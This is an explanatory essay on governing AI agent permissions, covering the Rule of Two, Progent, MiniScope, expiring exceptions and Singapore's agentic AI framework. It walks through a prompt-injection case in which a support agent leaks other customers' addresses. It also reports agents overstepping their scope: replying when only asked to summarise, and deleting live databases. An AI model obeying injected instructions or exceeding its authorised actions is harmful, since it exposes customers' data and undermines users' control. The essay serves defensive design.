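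The evidence on defaults is harder to apply to agents. When Microsoft turned on security defaults for existing customers, nearly all kept them, but a second sign-in factor takes most people a few seconds on a new device. An agent's restrictions can interrupt work all day, and many Claude Code users turned off permission prompts while those were still the default. The imaginary company should probably expect a larger share of its teams to turn off a restrictive agent default.

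### Permissions that are dangerous together

A phone user who grants an app access to the camera can judge that permission mostly by itself. For agents, the danger often comes from a combination. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) identifies three properties that an agent can have:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs, such as email from strangers.
- **B:** it can reach sensitive systems or private data.
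- **C:** it can change things or communicate with the outside.

Under the rule, an agent that works without supervision may have at most two of these in one session. Meta's example is an agent that manages a user's inbox. A spam email contains instructions to collect private messages and forward them to the attacker. This works only if the agent can read the spam, read the inbox and send mail, so removing any one of these abilities stops the attack. The agent could read mail only from trusted senders, work in a test account with no private data, or send new mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

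Approving tools one at a time misses such chains. Suppose a company has 30 tools, of which ten read outside text, ten read private data and ten send messages. Approving each one separately takes 30 decisions, but there are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 ways to pick one tool of each kind. No one has to review all 1,000. If the company labels each tool by kind, software can flag any session that has all three kinds.

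The imaginary company could easily create such a chain without anyone being careless. Its support team runs an agent that reads customers' emails and replies to them. The agent can't reach the customer database, so it has A and C but not B. The data team offers a lookup tool that returns a customer's address and orders. The tool can't change anything, and the data team lets every internal agent use it because the agents the team knows about only write internal reports.

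A support developer then connects the lookup tool so that replies can include delivery dates. Nobody grants a new permission, since both grants already exist. A stranger sends an email with hidden instructions, and the agent looks up ten other customers and puts their addresses in its reply. Reading the email, looking up a customer and sending a reply are all permitted, and a permission prompt for each step would look routine.

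The data team didn't know that its tool would serve an agent that reads strangers' emails, and the support team may not have known that the tool returns any customer's record. Only an office that can see both permissions is well placed to notice the problem. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes analyzing, before deployment, how permissions held by several agents combine across parts of an organization.

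The support team is better placed to choose the remedy. It could have a person check every reply, or do without delivery dates. It could also ask the data team to restrict each lookup to the customer whose email the agent is answering, and send replies only to the address on that customer's account. The last option keeps the delivery dates and removes the agent's access to other customers' data.

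Splitting the work between two agents doesn't necessarily help. If one agent reads the email and passes a summary to a second agent that can look up customers and reply, the summary may carry the attacker's instructions. The second agent is then processing untrustworthy input, even though it never opened the email.

Meta allows an agent to change which properties it has during a session. For example, it can browse the internet and then open internal systems if it permanently loses the ability to communicate externally. The web pages it has read may still mislead it, but it can't send out data from those systems.

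The Rule of Two helps prevent leaks caused by prompt injection but is a poor test for accidents. No one has reported that hostile text contributed to the PocketOS deletion. An agent that can access and change live data but doesn't process untrusted input has only two of the rule's three properties, so it satisfies the rule and can still delete the database. Meta says that the rule doesn't cover agents' mistakes or excessive privileges and describes it as a supplement to least privilege. Meta also acknowledges that human approval can fail as a safeguard if the user confirms without thinking.

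### Why person and purpose matter

The best argument against a uniform rule is that the same action can be right for one person and wrong for another. That is why Michael and Roesner's rule, which allows sharing passport details only with recognized airlines, doesn't suit every traveler.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains why such rules go wrong. Under this theory, information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which someone gave it. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) applies the theory to agents' actions. A norm specifies who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind it is, and the condition under which it may flow, such as consent. The airline rule specifies the receiver and the kind of information but not the condition. A specialist agency should receive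 the information if the traveler has asked it to book a trip, and an airline should not if the traveler only wanted to compare prices.

Blocking can also violate such a norm. According to *Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (2024), the theory counts it as a privacy violation if patients can't tell their doctors about their health. A security office therefore can't assume that the strictest rule is the safe choice.

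Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally that no fixed policy can stop every attack that misrepresents the context without also blocking some legitimate actions. Suppose someone emails an agent to request a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The agent should grant the request only if this is true, but the email would read the same either way.

That argument assumes the agent has no way to check, but it often can, because companies record approvals and requests. The imaginary company could allow an agent to pay a refund only if the finance system contains the approval, and to erase a customer's record only if that customer has an open erasure request. Both rules apply to everyone and still take purpose into account, so Nissenbaum's theory is an objection to rules that ignore purpose, not to all central rules.

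Many purposes aren't in any database, though. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the relevant settings and norms may be hard to identify in advance, because an agent can turn one instruction into actions across several services. If a company lets the model work out the norm instead, the model may do more than the user asked. In one of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiments, users asked an email assistant only to summarize their mail. The model, Llama 3.3 70B, also sent a reply in about half of the cases, and a version trained to resist prompt injection did so in 85% to 88%. The instructions left some room for interpretation, since they allowed replies that the user had authorized or that followed a verifiable company policy, and Llama 3.3 is an old model. But in a separate test that included newer models, agents treated permission for one request as covering another in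 the same message in up to 65% of cases.

The person instructing an agent may also be the wrong person to decide what it is allowed to do. Michael and Roesner point out that a customer service agent works for many people with different goals, so it can't let any one of them determine its permissions. In the support team's case, the customer who writes the email has no right to release the other ten customers' addresses.

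### Permissions made for one task

A company can combine the two arrangements by setting a ceiling for everyone and narrowing access beneath it. AWS already does this for accounts. For agents, researchers have proposed narrowing access again for each task. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) sets a ceiling for the whole task before the agent reads any repository files, and any sub-agents the agent creates must work within that ceiling.

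Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, provide one of the most detailed designs. Progent sits between the agent and its tools and checks each call against a list of rules about tools and their arguments. Suppose the support agent's task is to answer email 8812 from customer 4471. A language model that has seen the task, but not the email, might write these rules:

- Allow reading an email if its number is 8812.
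- Allow looking up a customer if the number is 4471.
- Allow sending a reply if it answers email 8812.

Ordinary software enforces the rules and blocks any call that no rule allows. If the agent follows an instruction in the email to look up customer 4472, the lookup fails.

The agent may learn something during the task that changes what it needs, so the model can propose new rules. Let A(P) be the set of calls that the current policy P allows, and A(P′) the set that the proposed policy P′ would allow. Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true, to look for a call that is in A(P′) but not in A(P). If there is no such call, then

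A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

and the change only narrows the agent's access, so Progent applies it automatically. If the solver finds one, the change needs approval. For example, hidden instructions might persuade the model to propose lookups of any customer. The solver would find that customer 4472 is newly allowed, and Progent would hold the change. Approval is also necessary if the new policy removes ten permissions and adds one. The agent's access therefore can't grow without approval, even if an attacker has fooled the model that writes the rules.

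In Progent, a company can add fixed rules that override the task's own rules. No task can allow a call that a fixed rule forbids. But if a fixed rule allows a call, the task's rules can't narrow that permission. In AWS, by contrast, an organization's Allow statement grants nothing until the account also allows the action. A security office that copied its AWS allow list into Progent would therefore grant everything on the list to every task. To limit what tasks can do without granting them anything, the office would need to write only prohibitions and leave everything else to the task's rules.

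Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with hidden instructions meant to divert the agent.

| Setup | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No defense | 39.9% |
| Initial rules only, with no updates | 2.5% |
| Updates allowed, every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the initial rules and every expansion | 0% |

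The agent completed about as many ordinary tasks with Progent as without it. On another benchmark, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

The initial rules account for 37.4 of the 38.9 percentage points of improvement between no defense and the 1.0% result. That result doesn't test the protection against growing access, because the simulated approver accepted every expansion. The experiment mainly shows that a model can usually predict which tools a task needs before it reads anything hostile.

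Only 6% of the updates were expansions, so a person would have few to review. Developers would probably not review them as well as the person in the experiment did, given how many dangerous commands Anthropic's testers approved. The main tests also used GPT-4o, an old model. Only 6.8% of the attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded without Progent, and 0.5% succeeded with it, so Progent's absolute benefit is smaller for models that resist injection better.

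Progent's guarantee is only as good as its rules, as *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out. The paper adds that hostile tool results may lead an update to loosen the rules, which can still happen if the approver accepts everything. If one of the tools is a command line, the rule has to match the text of a command, so reworded commands are a problem again. A call can also satisfy a correct rule when the reason for the call is out of date. For example, the privacy team's agent might erase a record an hour after the customer withdrew the request. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) describes the general case, in which the evidence behind a task has gone stale.

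Zhu and colleagues' MiniScope is less precise but doesn't rely on a model to write the rules. The agent submits its plan, and a solver selects the cheapest set of OAuth scopes that covers every call in it. In the usual notation, it minimizes

Σ cost(v) · x(v)

where x(v) is 1 if the solver selects scope v and 0 if it doesn't, and each planned call must fall within at least one selected scope. The user then approves any scope the agent doesn't already have. When the researchers asked leading commercial models to choose the scopes instead, they found the smallest set only 70% to 83% of the time. MiniScope made tasks take 1% to 6% longer, excluding the time users spent on approvals.

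The weak point is how the cost of each scope is set. Zhu and colleagues count the operations that a scope permits, so a scope that can only delete a mailbox costs less than one that offers five ways to read it. They let developers substitute other costs, and it would be sensible for a security office to set these centrally. The office could assign a high cost to every scope that can delete or send, and each task would still determine which scopes the agent needs. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) adds that MiniScope's designers don't discuss whether there is always a single best set of scopes. Two sets with the same cost could expose different data, and someone would have to judge which to use.

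### Exceptions with an owner and an end date

Some teams need access that the ceiling forbids. If the research team has to move its databases to a new server, its agent may need delete access to the old ones for two weeks. The security office can grant this as an exception that names the databases, the person responsible and the end date.

The end date matters because a permission that was right when granted can outlast its purpose. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes between authorizing each call correctly and maintaining least privilege for as long as a grant lasts. An agent might make only permitted calls during the move and still be able to delete databases a year later. MiniScope's users can limit a permission to one operation or one session, but a two-week project needs a permission that expires after two weeks.

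Suppose each of the company's 200 teams needs two exceptions a year, for 30 days each. Without end dates, the company would have 1,200 open exceptions after three years. With end dates, about 33 would be open at any time (400 × 30/365), few enough for one person to review. But some jobs would fail when an exception expired too early. If each exception has a named owner, the office can warn that person a few days before it expires and ask whether the work is finished. The owner should be a person with the authority to stop the agent, and a new owner has to take over when that person changes teams.

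Exceptions also let people wait to decide until they know what they need. In Yan's experiment, participants who wrote rules in advance mostly chose "ask". A team that requests deletion for a particular move can be much more specific.

The office still has to determine whether the team needs everything it requests. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that could help. It reads an agent's rules file, lists the permissions its instructions require, and runs the same task with and without each one. If the finished code passes its tests both times, the task didn't need that permission. The program flagged all 314 malicious rules files in the evaluation and wrongly flagged 3 of 85 harmless ones, at an average cost of 22 cents a file.

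Checking one file for each of 200 teams would cost about $44, and the office wouldn't have to understand each team's work. But it would have to interpret the results carefully. A permission to restore backups looks unnecessary in any test where nothing goes wrong. Removing permissions one at a time can also mislead when two are substitutes. If an agent can fetch a file in either of two ways, the task still succeeds when either permission is removed but fails when both are.

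### Official guidance on organizations and users

Singapore has issued some of the most explicit guidance on how to divide these duties. The government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published the first version of its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It updated the framework on May 20 with case studies and advice on third-party agents and multi-agent systems, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

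IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) assigns most of the work to the organization. The organization should limit which tools and systems an agent can reach, control the agent's identity, and define who is responsible for what, internally and among its vendors. It should also decide when a person must approve an action, particularly a high-stakes or irreversible one. Finally, it should test agents before deployment, introduce them gradually and monitor them afterwards.

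End users are responsible for using agents properly, but the organization must first tell them what the agent can do, which data it can access and what their own duties are. IMDA distinguishes people who only interact with an agent from those who build agents into their work. Mondaq's *Singapore's Framework for Agentic AI Systems* gives customer service as an example of the first and coding assistants as an example of the second. People in the second group, which includes the imaginary company's developers, also need training in how to oversee the agent and keep up their own skills.

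IMDA is less restrictive than the six agencies whose advice the Australian Signals Directorate published, because it accepts agents taking high-stakes actions if a person approves them. Both IMDA and the agencies want the organization to decide where approval is needed, and IMDA considers continuous human oversight of every workflow impractical at scale.

The duty to inform users that IMDA describes applies well to the Replit and PocketOS incidents, because neither Lemkin nor Crane knew that an agent could delete live data. Holding either of them responsible would have been more reasonable if the platform had told them about this risk. Anthropic's experiment with professional testers suggests that training users is a weaker safeguard.

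IMDA also recommends regular audits of whether human oversight still works. These audits would address that weakness more directly. The company could occasionally run Anthropic's experiment on its own developers. If most of them approve the planted command, the company shouldn't count its permission prompts as a safeguard, even if it has clearly explained the developers' responsibilities.
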